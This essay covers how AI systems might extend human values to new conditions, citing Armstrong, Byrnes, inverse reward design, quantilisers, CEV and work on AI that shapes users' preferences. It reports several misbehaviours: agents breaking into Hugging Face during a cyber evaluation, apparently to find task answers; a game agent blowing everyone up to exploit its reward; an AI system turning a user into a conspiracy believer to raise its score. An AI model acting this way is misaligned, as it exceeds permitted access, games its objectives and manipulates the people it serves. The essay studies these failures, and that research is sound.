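In 2014, Nick Bostrom described how hard it would be to give a machine a goal such as happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operations and memory addresses.

Some writers now think language models have removed much of this difficulty, because a model learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word, and developers can state a goal in plain English. In 2022, people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human feedback, to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Models can also infer the point of a request that would be harmful to answer literally. In one example, a child asks how to find the farm where the family dog has gone to live, and the model suggests that the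 child ask their parents.

Defenders of this view also cite evidence that narrow training can change a model's behavior more widely. Models fine-tuned only to write insecure code have become unpleasant and broadly misaligned in unrelated conversations. This is worrying for safety, but it suggests that models connect different kinds of bad conduct much as people do. If so, training a model to behave well in some situations might also improve its behavior in others.

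People who hold the careful version of this position think that aligning AI with human values has become tractable. They accept that users can still trick models into ignoring their values, that models sometimes fail without being tricked, and that nobody knows how far the models' values generalise. The debt example fits this version well, because a model that handles familiar cases adequately may still fail when the meaning changes slightly.

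### Byrnes and the moving concept of flourishing

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that a learned concept would safely guide an AI through radical change. In a 2025 essay, he imagines engineers finding the concept of "human flourishing" inside an advanced AI and giving the AI a powerful, permanent desire for it.

Byrnes thinks of a concept as a bundle of associations, and in a new situation some can apply while others don't. For instance, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith might fit some of our associations with helping him and conflict with others. A person in doubt would keep thinking and check each way of looking at the case against social instincts such as compassion. An AI with a fixed concept would lack those instincts, so it might form a preference almost at random or become indifferent.

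He thinks people overlook this because "flourishing" partly means "good". When they ask whether the songwriter in the machine-run society is flourishing, they consider her life from several angles and decide how they feel about it. The concept then seems to have covered the new case all along, although they needed new moral reasoning to reach their answer.

One reader replied that Byrnes "undersells" how well current AIs extend human moral judgement to new situations. The reader guessed that Byrnes's view of possible futures, after a day's reflection, would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's, but added that letting such a poorly aligned system control the future would probably still be bad.

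Another reader argued that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about unusual cases, using moral ideas they have absorbed from human culture. On this view, instincts explain less of morality than Byrnes supposes. People lived alongside slavery for most of history without objecting, and their compassion expanded only through argument and culture. Byrnes answered that he might have been missing something about how well people themselves handle new moral situations.

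The two sides disagree less about today's chatbots than this exchange suggests. Byrnes considers current language models basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people. His argument is about future systems that learn much more from reinforcement. He also doubts that strange scenarios are a fair test of today's models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a scenario can be bizarre without being new to a model. A new scenario would be more like the present day as seen by an ancient Egyptian.

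A model that can write out a long moral argument has at least part of what Byrnes says a fixed concept lacks. It would still have to reach conclusions that people would accept on reflection, and it would have to act on them.

### Armstrong and the missing ground truth

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2026 that larger models and more data won't reliably teach an AI how to extend human values. An AI can test its beliefs about the world by checking its predictions. If the concepts "human" and "money" stop helping it predict events, it can drop them and model atoms directly. But it can't test its values this way, because its predictions may be as good as ever even if its idea of a person no longer covers someone who matters.

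He adds that an AI could work out what people would have wanted and then pursue something else, so his argument covers behaviour as well as judgement.

People's reactions provide some correction in ordinary life, as when users noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. Armstrong also needs a human standard, because he hopes to test whether an AI extends values at least as well as any human would. His proposed procedure, in which an AI first notices that a case is new, would use human answers too. The lack of an external test matters most where people have no experience to guide their reactions.

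Armstrong illustrates his view with a single prompt. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes refuted him by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told the chatbot Claude Fable 5 about a scientist with a similar definition. In the prompt, a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says the fellow cannot be human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The chatbot's reply argued that the fellow was human and mentioned Diogenes, but did not mention that the fellow might be a chicken.

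This anecdote involves one prompt and one model, and Armstrong reports no comparison with people. He admits the wording was misleading, and many human readers would presumably have pictured a man too.

Commenters raised several objections:

- Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas a language model receives only a few words. Its mistake may come from missing information rather than poor generalisation.
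- Language models generalise worse than people, but critics exaggerate how much worse, and earlier kinds of AI could do almost none of this. The commenter who made this point thought household robots would be a better test than most benchmarks.
- It is unclear how anyone would verify that an AI's actions meet its moral goals.

Armstrong replied that developers can usually adapt a model to any problem once they have turned that problem into a test, but new failures then appear elsewhere. His example was self-driving cars, which he said still need human oversight because they cannot handle novel situations consistently. He also conceded that both sides can treat the record as strong confirmation of their views, because each new model solves old problems but shows new failures. Testing successive models on unpublished cases, before any developer could train on them, would help to decide between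 the two views.

One commenter was more concerned about behaviour, arguing that a pretrained model may understand human concepts fairly well and then acquire other goals when developers train it to succeed at tasks. The commenter's example was a cyber evaluation in July 2026, during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter thought the agents were looking for the answers to one of the evaluation's tasks. A better grasp of unfamiliar moral cases would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

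### Testing judgements about a life nobody has lived

Any human baseline for the machine-run society would come from people who have never lived there. Suppose a thousand people and a language model read a description of the songwriter's life, and all predict that she would rate it 5 out of 10. The model would get a perfect score on a test of agreement with humans. But if people who lived that way were thriving and rated their lives 8, the model's prediction and the thousand human predictions would all be three points too low.

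Comparing models' forecasts with the outcomes of past upheavals would avoid this problem, but current models were trained on text describing those outcomes. A model asked how unemployed Germans felt after retiring might reproduce the published result rather than predict it. Training a model only on earlier text would prevent this, but that model might be too weak for the comparison to be informative.

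Behaviour is even harder to test, because a chatbot's thoughtful answer about the songwriter does not decide how millions of people will live, and an agent in a small simulation cannot create the conditions in which its values might fail.

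## What can designers do about situations the data never covered?

Designers can't test a proxy in a machine-run society before one exists, but they can decide what a system should do when its data no longer determine the answer. It could keep several interpretations of its objective, ask a person, optimise less aggressively, or try to work out why people made the choices in its data. Researchers have mostly tried these ideas on images, small games and robots, where they can check whether the system's answer is right.

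### Keeping several hypotheses

In HappyFaces, an image benchmark from Stuart Armstrong's start-up Aligned AI, every labelled photograph of a smiling face has the word HAPPY written on it, and every unsmiling face has SAD. A program could fit these labels by recognising expressions or by reading the words. It also gets unlabelled images, including some where the word and expression conflict, such as a smiling face marked SAD. It has to use these to build both classifiers, without anyone telling it what the two options are. A person can then show which classifier she wants by labelling one conflicting image.

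A program that produced the word-reading classifier twice would score 75%, because it would get every word right and half the expressions. Only a higher score shows that the program has separated words from expressions. The task gets harder as images whose word and expression conflict become rarer. In Aligned AI's own comparison, the best result was 92.5% when one unlabelled image in ten was a conflict. The best average over conflict rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903, where 1 would be perfect.

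In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains how the unlabelled images help. His example uses images of one handwritten digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones. People see the top digit and the bottom digit as the two features, but a program could use the upper left curve of a zero or any of hundreds of other fragments. In unlabelled images with a zero above a one, the two digits differ, so the program can learn that the distinction between top and bottom matters. If the unlabelled images instead mixed the left and right halves of digits, the program would need different classifiers.

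In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed a general method of this kind. Their running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand.

1. Train one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head has to predict the labels in the training data.
2. Show the network unlabelled examples from the new setting, and penalise any two heads whose predictions there are statistically dependent.
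3. Find the examples on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert. Ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The penalty in step 2 is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. An animal classifier and a background classifier agree on some new images and disagree on others, so knowing one answer reveals little about the other. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because a head could use the same features as another head and give the opposite answers.

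The researchers tested the method on a modified version of Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds. They removed every training image in which the background didn't match the bird, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a model handled worst. Two separately trained networks, combined in the usual way, scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, probably because both had learned to rely on the background. When the researchers used extra labels to pick the better of the two heads trained to differ, it scored 82.4%. In another task, a single label was enough to find the better head.

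The method did less well on CelebA, a dataset of faces. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, while the best rival reached 81.1%. But the rival needed information about the groups to choose its settings, and fell to 40.6% without it.

For wellbeing, the main obstacle is a lack of unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues had photographs from the new setting and lacked only the labels, but nobody has records of lives in the machine-run society. Designers could write descriptions of such lives, but these would separate only the features the writers thought to separate. Armstrong also acknowledges in the AXRP interview that extrapolation can fail because there are too many options and a bad choice among them would do too much harm.

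An optimising agent can produce some unfamiliar examples itself. Armstrong's later work includes a small game in which players save fleeing people by drilling through obstacles so they can leave the screen on the right. A yellow bar grows with each escape. Players can also blow people up, which is almost never a good idea and makes a large yellow frowning face appear.

The agent learned a reward from recordings of good play, but it mostly learned to reward the growth of the yellow bar. The frowning face covered the bar in yellow and scored even higher than a rescue, so the agent blew everyone up.

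To correct this, the agent compared the scenes that scored highest under its learned reward with the rewarded scenes in the recordings. A classifier immediately distinguished the two sets, more easily than it distinguished early levels from later ones. The agent then learned a second reward, with the suspicious scenes marked as bad, that was very close to the true reward. When it acted on the lower of the two rewards, it saved people in almost every case. Training on an equally weighted mix was unstable because one reward was higher for saving everyone and the other for killing them.

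This correction assumes that unfamiliar scenes with high scores are bad. Armstrong notes that they could also be a clever new way of getting what the designer wanted. If a proxy gave high scores to contented lives without jobs, those lives would look as suspicious as the explosions did, and the agent would learn to avoid them.

### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

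The method assumes that Alice is good, though not perfect, at choosing a reward function that works in the places she has in mind. Let w be the true weights on each type of terrain, and let φ be the average amount of each type that the robot would cross in those places if it followed Alice's function. Then

P(w | Alice's function) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, and β is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the functions she might have written, which corrects for weights that would make any function look good. Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each function, so the researchers approximated it.

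The places Alice considered had no lava, so the amount of lava in φ is zero whatever function she writes. The weight on lava drops out of the exponential and out of Z(w). The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her function and should be exactly as unsure about it as before.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. In an invented example, the robot loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them across lava, and a detour takes 10 steps. The robot assigns equal probability to each square of lava adding −10, 0 or 10 points.

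| Points per lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average score still drives through the lava, but one that compares the worst scores, −26 and −10, takes the detour. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their inference with cautious planning. In their simulated grid world, the literal robot crossed the lava and the cautious one went around it, even when it had no ready-made lava detector. In another test, one sensor classified some squares as grass while another classified them as the target. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors classified as the target.

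The idea partly suits learned proxies, because a survey records how its respondents lived. But a survey rarely records what all its respondents had in common, such as living in an economy that needs human labour. Caution also helps less when every option involves something new. Alice's robot could find a route without lava, but every plan for the machine-run society includes something no survey has covered.

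### Noticing a new case and asking about it

Designers often try to detect unfamiliar cases with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same data. If the models disagree about a case, the data probably don't determine the answer. But models with the same inductive bias can all give the same wrong answer, as the two networks in the bird experiment probably did. In the work-and-purpose example, ten models biased toward small weights would all set a to 1 and score the new resident at 4. Their agreement would make the score look reliable, although other functions fit the data equally well.

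Out-of-distribution detection avoids this by comparing a new case directly with the training data. It can miss cases like the songwriter's, where the recorded features are all ordinary, and it also flags many differences that don't matter. Armstrong wants a detector that responds only when a case is new in a way that could affect values.

A rare problem is hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 decisions involve something new that matters. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will miss 10 important cases and raise 585 alarms, of which 495 are false. The person reviewing these alarms may soon stop reading them carefully.

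A person teaches the system much more by labelling the cases on which the hypotheses disagree most than by labelling each strange image. When the heads in Lee and colleagues' method disagree about a photograph, her label also shows which rule to apply to every other photograph.

Questions about wellbeing are harder to put to people than questions about images. One reader of Armstrong's work pointed out that an image classifier can show someone a picture, but an advanced system's concepts might be too complicated to display. The system could use its own intelligence to find out what people want in an ambiguous case, but it would need a motive to do so, and this safety check could not protect against a fault in that motive.

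The person may also know no more than the system. Someone can recognize a cow in the desert, but she has never seen a society without work. She will know more about related cases that people have lived through, such as retirement. Designers could also ask people what they would conclude after ideal reflection, though this raises the separate problem of whose reflection should count.

### Limiting optimisation

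Worst-case choice rates each option by its lowest score under any plausible hypothesis, then picks the option with the highest rating. This removes the incentive to pursue a plan that only one hypothesis rates highly. It works only if the hypotheses use comparable scales, but scores learned from comparisons have an arbitrary zero point.

For example, suppose one proxy scores two plans at 3 and 5, another scores them at 6 and 2, and the plan with the higher worst score wins. The worst scores are 3 and 2, so the first plan wins. Adding 100 to both of the second proxy's scores doesn't change how it ranks the plans, but the worst scores become 3 and 5, so the second plan wins. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a version that measures each score against a baseline, which removes the effect of such shifts. The designers then have to choose the baseline, such as an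 ordinary life today.

A *quantiliser*, an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, limits optimisation without requiring designers to list hypotheses. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as plans that human officials might propose. It keeps the fraction q with the highest proxy scores and picks one of those actions at random.

The earlier example was a proxy that scores a million plans correctly except for one disastrous plan, which it ranks highest. If the base distribution gives every plan the same chance and true wellbeing is spread evenly from 0 to 8, the results are as follows.

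| Plans kept | Chance of the disastrous plan | Expected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the highest-scoring one | 100% | 0 |
| Top 0.01% | 1% | 7.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.01% | 7.96 |
| Top 10% | 0.001% | 7.60 |
| All | 0.0001% | 4.00 |

Keeping the top 1% does almost as well as the best possible plan and nearly eliminates the risk. In general, if disastrous plans have probability p in the base distribution, a quantiliser that keeps the top fraction q picks one with probability at most p/q, however wrong the proxy's scores for them are.

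The guarantee weakens when disastrous plans are common. If 1,000 of the million plans were disastrous but had falsely high scores, keeping the top 1% would lead to disaster one time in ten. Risks also add up. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per decision has a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions.

A radical change can also make the base distribution unsafe. The plans officials used to propose were mostly harmless in a world of jobs, but that is no evidence that they would be harmless after work disappears. For example, a familiar plan to retrain people could waste years of their lives if the jobs no longer exist. A quantiliser limits the damage from searching too hard for a high score, but it doesn't protect against ordinary plans that have become harmful because the world changed.

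### Working out the intent behind the data

Another approach uses a language model to infer why people acted as they did. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tested this on robot arms. When a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, the robot might learn only to avoid laptops, but the person probably meant to keep liquids away from anything that water can damage.

GIFT gives a language model examples of what the person did and examples of other behaviour in the same scenes. The model summarises the difference as an intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters an unfamiliar object, the model decides whether the object serves that intent. The learned reward function stays the same, but the robot scores an object that serves the intent as though it were the matching object from training, and treats any other unfamiliar object as a distraction.

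For example, a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush might come across modelling clay and a toothbrush. The toothbrush resembles the paintbrush in name and appearance, but the clay fits the person's intent if they are collecting art supplies. If they wanted only painting supplies, the clay would be irrelevant.

The researchers used four tabletop tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. The test objects came from a pool of more than 50 and had not appeared in training. The researchers compared GIFT with methods based on appearance or word similarity, and with the same language model given no stated intent. Each method had to predict which of two possible movements the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two. Tests on a physical arm gave similar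 results, with the planner favouring the clay for the backpack and an iPhone for the drawer of valuables.

These are good results for new objects with familiar purposes. Amin and colleagues also prove that the error from substituting one situation for another is bounded by an amount that depends on how dissimilar the two are, given the intent. However, the language model classifies each object as either equivalent or irrelevant. Whenever it classifies two objects as equivalent, the bound is zero, which is valid only if the classification is correct.

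GIFT also has no calibrated measure of confidence and cannot abstain in uncertain cases. The model sometimes generates intents that are too broad or too narrow. The experiments also supplied clean descriptions of objects, which a robot might not have in practice.

Scoring the songwriter this way would require information about why people in the survey worked. If they worked to be useful to others, the system might score her at 7.5, like someone with a job, but if they worked to earn a living, it would score her at 6.0, like someone without one. As with de Blanc's translation between ontologies, her score could not fall outside the range of the old cases either way, even if her life were better than any of them.

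### Armstrong's procedure

In 2026, Armstrong proposed a more ambitious procedure based on how he thinks people deal with new situations:

- They notice that a situation doesn't fit their usual concepts.
- They work out which concepts do apply, and whether they need a new one.
- They weigh these concepts to reach a verdict. If a new concept proves useful, they keep it for later cases.

People also keep checking whether their concepts fit while they weigh them, which is why arguments often turn into disputes about words. Armstrong says ordinary classifiers don't detect a poor fit. He thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts, but only once they have the right ones.

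The concepts used to describe a situation can determine how it is judged. Armstrong points out that someone could make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, by leaving out the central facts. Similarly, the songwriter can be accurately described as an unemployed woman who depends on others for her income, or as a composer whose neighbours look forward to her next song. A system might reason correctly from either description alone and still misjudge her life.

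Parts of the procedure would be useful on their own. A system that only detected a misfit could stop and alert a person, and one that also found the relevant concepts could ask a better question. Armstrong expects the system to ask fewer such questions as it learns from the answers.

So far, there is evidence for only parts of the procedure. In the game with the yellow bar, an agent noticed a misfit and corrected a reward, but it did not understand the scenes or have to choose between concepts. Armstrong has not demonstrated the complete procedure on a problem involving people's lives. He believes much of the human skill is unconscious, so designers may struggle to specify what they are trying to copy. He also has a stake in the idea, since he is looking for funding to develop it, possibly as a company.

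A system that can extend values to new situations could also be more dangerous, because it will probably get better at understanding those situations and so become more capable in general. Armstrong accepts this risk and argues that it is better to take it early, while systems are weaker and easier to change.

### Comparing the decision rules

The work-and-purpose functions, a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2 with a between 0 and 2, show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a system must choose between two ways of life for a community. Option A is the new resident's life, with no work and a lot of purpose, (0, 4). Option B has a little of each, (1.5, 1.5).

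B scores 3 whatever a is, because it lies on the line where work and purpose are equal. A scores 8 − 4a, which could be anything from 0 to 8. If every value of a is equally likely, A averages 4.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst score | 0 | 3 | B |
| Highest average score | 4 | 3 | A |
| Smallest possible regret | 3 | 5 | A |

If only purpose matters, choosing B gives a regret of 5 points, because B scores 3 and A would have scored 8. If only work matters, choosing A gives a regret of 3. Two cautious designers could therefore disagree, since one who wants to minimise the largest possible regret will choose A, while one who wants to avoid the worst outcome will choose B. A quantiliser whose base distribution contained only lives from the survey would never choose A, because nobody surveyed lived that way.

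Each rule also depends on assumptions that the data don't supply. A has the higher average only if the average value of a is below 1.25, and nothing in the survey justifies treating all values of a as equally likely. The worst case depends on which values of a the designers consider possible. If a could be as high as 3, A's lowest score would fall to −4.

The system can settle the choice by asking a person whether people would be better off under A than under B. It only needs to know whether a is below 1.25, not its exact value. A reliable answer raises the expected score from 4 to about 4.56. But if the person is guessing and the system follows her answer, the expected score falls to 3.5. If her answers are equally reliable for every value of a, she must be right more than about 74% of the time for following them to be better than choosing A without asking.

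If a choice can be reversed, trying A may be better than asking people to imagine it. In the next table, we assume that the community chooses for ten years, that yearly scores add up, and that one year of A is enough to measure a exactly.

| Plan | Average total | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| B for ten years | 30 | 30 |
| A for ten years | 40 | 0 |
| A for one year, then the better option | 45 | 27 |

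The trial has the highest average and, at worst, scores 3 points less than never leaving B. It also gives some protection if the designers have left out a hypothesis. For example, a function that penalizes any imbalance between work and purpose would also fit the survey perfectly, but it could put A far below 0. None of the three rules in the earlier table would account for this possibility if the designers had not listed it. A trial would reveal the problem after one bad year, provided people could still go back.

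Trials of life without work would be less conclusive. The participants would have grown up expecting to work, and their friends elsewhere would still have jobs, so a poor result might reflect the old society more than the new one. People might also change what they mean by a wellbeing rating of 7 during the trial. And if a whole country gave up its jobs for a year, it might lose some of the skills and institutions it needed to go back.

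## Who or what should decide how human values extend to new conditions?

Suppose the machine-run society must decide who looks after its old people. One town gives the job to machines, and a neighbouring town leaves it to sons and daughters. Fifty years later, researchers know everything they could want to know about both towns. The old people in both are equally healthy and cheerful. Residents of each town rate their own lives at 8 out of 10 and say they would rate life in the other town at 6. The planners of a new town have to choose between machine care and family care.

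For most of history, an old man whose children neglected him was likely to go without care. People who praised devoted children could have been praising the care, the devotion or both, and their judgements about the cases they knew are consistent with each of these. Machines can now provide the care and free the children for other things, but if the devotion mattered too, the machine-care town has lost something. The planners can't settle this by learning more facts about the towns, and even if one extension of past values is correct, they need a way to find it.

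They could ask what wiser versions of people would want, trust the people who will live in the town, follow a standard negotiated for their role, or continue in the direction morals have taken so far.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his *volition*, which is roughly what he would choose if he knew the relevant facts.

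*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. An advanced AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured further together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agree. The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

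Yudkowsky describes three reasons for such a system to hesitate:

- *Spread*: the prediction could come out several ways. A woman might end up favouring either kind of care, depending on choices she has yet to make.
- *Muddle*: her wishes conflict. She would resent looking after her father and would also resent a machine for doing it.
- *Distance*: the result would be hard to explain to her as she is now.

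These should weaken a recommendation to act more than a warning against acting. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. In the new town, a system following this rule might keep both kinds of care available. Later in the essay, however, he makes the rules about agreement optional, because they could make the programmers' first design too hard to change. He intends CEV only as a starting procedure, which the imagined people could replace or shut down.

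Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is one idealised person to consult. Designers can make a machine with an explicitly coded goal cleverer and check that the goal has stayed the same. But people's values are a tangle of feelings, habits and principles that idealisation is supposed to turn into something definite, so nobody has a finished set of values to check the process against.

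Suppose a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before she reads it and as a revelation afterwards, so it is unclear whether her idealised self should have read it. The order of experiences could matter too. Someone who nurses her father for ten years and then studies the case for care by machines might reach a different view from someone who does so in the opposite order, even if both end up knowing the same facts.

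Someone choosing a method of idealisation could use whichever one she favours today, but she may be torn between methods or favour one that would mislead her. Using the method that her idealised self would favour is circular. It also rules out very little, because successful brainwashing could leave its victims approving of the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, although they might also converge. Learning more can give people new interests as well as better ways to pursue their old ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation, would end up. It would be strange to claim that the hunter had wanted to know this all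 along.

A defender of idealisation can reply that partial agreement is enough. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote their resources to eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake even if they disagree about much else. He suggests treating them as advisers and accepting that he has to decide how far to trust them. Such advisers could warn the new town against abandoning its old people, which nobody proposed, but they might still disagree about whether machines or families should provide the care.

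A learned system would also have trouble predicting what the advisers would say. Someone who has read everything and thought for a thousand years is herself out of distribution, and there are no records of her opinions to check predictions against.

According to Armstrong, CEV extrapolates a *person*, so once designers have defined the idealised person, her values provide the answer. His own approach, value extrapolation, extends *concepts and features* instead, so it can begin without any knowledge of human psychology. For the new town, designers using CEV would work out what better-informed residents would choose, while those using value extrapolation would examine how "looked after by her family" separates into safety, company and devotion once machines can provide some of these.

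Armstrong worries that idealising a person could end in bad values, though he thinks a later version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) reduces this problem. His own approach doesn't need an idealised person, but someone still has to judge how much devotion matters once it no longer goes together with safety.

### The people who will live there

The planners could instead let the new town's residents judge. They will know what their form of care is like and will have to live with it. But people in each of the two existing towns approve of the care they have, so the new residents may approve of whatever the planners choose.

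Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when a person has adjusted it to the options available. Jon Elster's best-known example is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. In a survey after the Bengal famine of 1943, widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did. Women who have learned to expect little may not think a chronic illness is worth complaining about, so Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier.

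Martha Nussbaum argues that governments should make certain capabilities available to everyone, including bodily health, play and relationships with others, even if people who have never had them do not ask for them. Her view resembles an objective list account of wellbeing, but it leaves people free to decide whether to use each capability.

Adapting isn't always a mistake. A dancer who takes up painting after an injury may come to love it without deceiving herself. Elster distinguished unnoticed adjustments from deliberate efforts to change what one wants. Planners could therefore give extra weight to residents who have experienced both kinds of care and are free to move. This helps less if nearly everyone grew up with one kind, and because of response shift, a rating of 8 in one town could mean something different from an 8 in the other. Nussbaum's list might not settle the question either,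 since both towns could provide everything on it.

### When an AI system can change its judges

Adaptive preferences become more dangerous when an AI system benefits from creating them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by modifying the standard reinforcement learning model. In their version, a person's cognitive state θ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function Rθ, and the system's actions can change her state. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have.

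Their simplest example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state when the system acts | Value of doing nothing | Value of showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system adds up his evaluations as he makes them. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing him conspiracies scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 but showing him conspiracies scores 100. For any period longer than two steps, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a believer, even though he objects at the start.

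Designers could choose a different version of Bob as the judge. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Whose evaluation counts | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Using Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most people would want here. But if he had started as a believer, the same rule would keep him a believer, and the system would restore his belief if he lost it. Asking him again later might not help, because a believer would ask to stay as he is.

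Serving people's initial preferences doesn't prevent a system from influencing them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he was.

The numbers for Bob also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has more energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be tired. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to the system that turned Bob into a believer. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so no rule based only on that structure can recommend the nudge without also recommending the conspiracies. Designers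 have to add a judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could lead to undesirable influence or make a system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective they propose allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing passes this test.

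The new town doesn't have that option, because someone has to look after the old people and either choice will shape what residents come to want. Carroll and colleagues accept that it can be hard to say what doing nothing means in practice.

The examples from Carroll and colleagues show that these objectives can fail, but not how often they would fail with real people. The examples also assume that the designers know every version of a person's preferences and how each action changes them. This makes the result more troubling, because better measurement of preferences would not remove the problem. Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of how to do it.

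### Standards negotiated for particular roles

A doctor should not manipulate a patient, even if the patient would be grateful afterwards. This rule comes from what we expect of doctors, so we can apply it without deciding whether the patient's preferences before or after the manipulation should count. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards of this kind instead of maximising anyone's preferences.

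People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and differ between contexts. A single reward function may misrepresent someone who does not regard two values as exchangeable. For example, she might refuse to say how many hours of leisure would make up for missing her father's last illness.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system with a narrow task should follow standards specific to that task, and that a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on these standards, which can differ between systems. People therefore don't have to agree on a single ranking of all possible futures.

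In the new town, a robot that gives out medicine would have different duties from a chatbot that keeps old people company. Residents who disagree about the value of devotion could still agree that the chatbot must not discourage children from visiting. They could also forbid the town's planning system from abolishing either kind of care without a vote.

The main difficulty is deciding who can revise the standards. Agreements about a role depend on what people expect it to involve, and radical change can alter the role. In a society without careers, for example, the old duties of a careers adviser would give little guidance. If a company revises the standards, users have to trust the company. If today's users revise them, they may bind people who are not yet born. If the AI system helps run the negotiations, it might influence the people who set its standards, much as Bob's system influenced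 Bob.

Supporters can reply that professions already revise their codes as medicine and technology change, and that open negotiations let people object. This reply is most convincing when change is slow enough for people to see how each revision works. If a system transforms a society within a few years, negotiators may have to set duties for roles that nobody has yet performed. An agreement may also reflect adaptive preferences, since people with low expectations are likely to ask for little.

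### Learning from past moral change

People have revised their moral standards many times, so a system might learn how to extend values from the record of those changes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test this. It combines texts from the 13th to the 21st century with 18 language models, each trained on texts from a particular century to stand in for people of that time.

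In one task, an AI system has to keep up with values as they change. In another, it has to predict the values of a later period. In a third, the system affects the simulated people while learning from them. This task is closest to Bob's case.

The researchers built the historical models from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. A model meant to represent the 13th century may therefore keep some modern attitudes. Surviving texts also come mostly from people who could write and whose work others chose to preserve.

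Even a perfect forecast would not show that later values are better. Over several centuries, many families have handed over tasks like teaching children and nursing the sick to schools and hospitals. A system that continued this trend would probably recommend machine care for the old. But the trend might reflect longer working hours or convenience more than moral insight. People who grow up after a change also tend to judge earlier generations by the new values.

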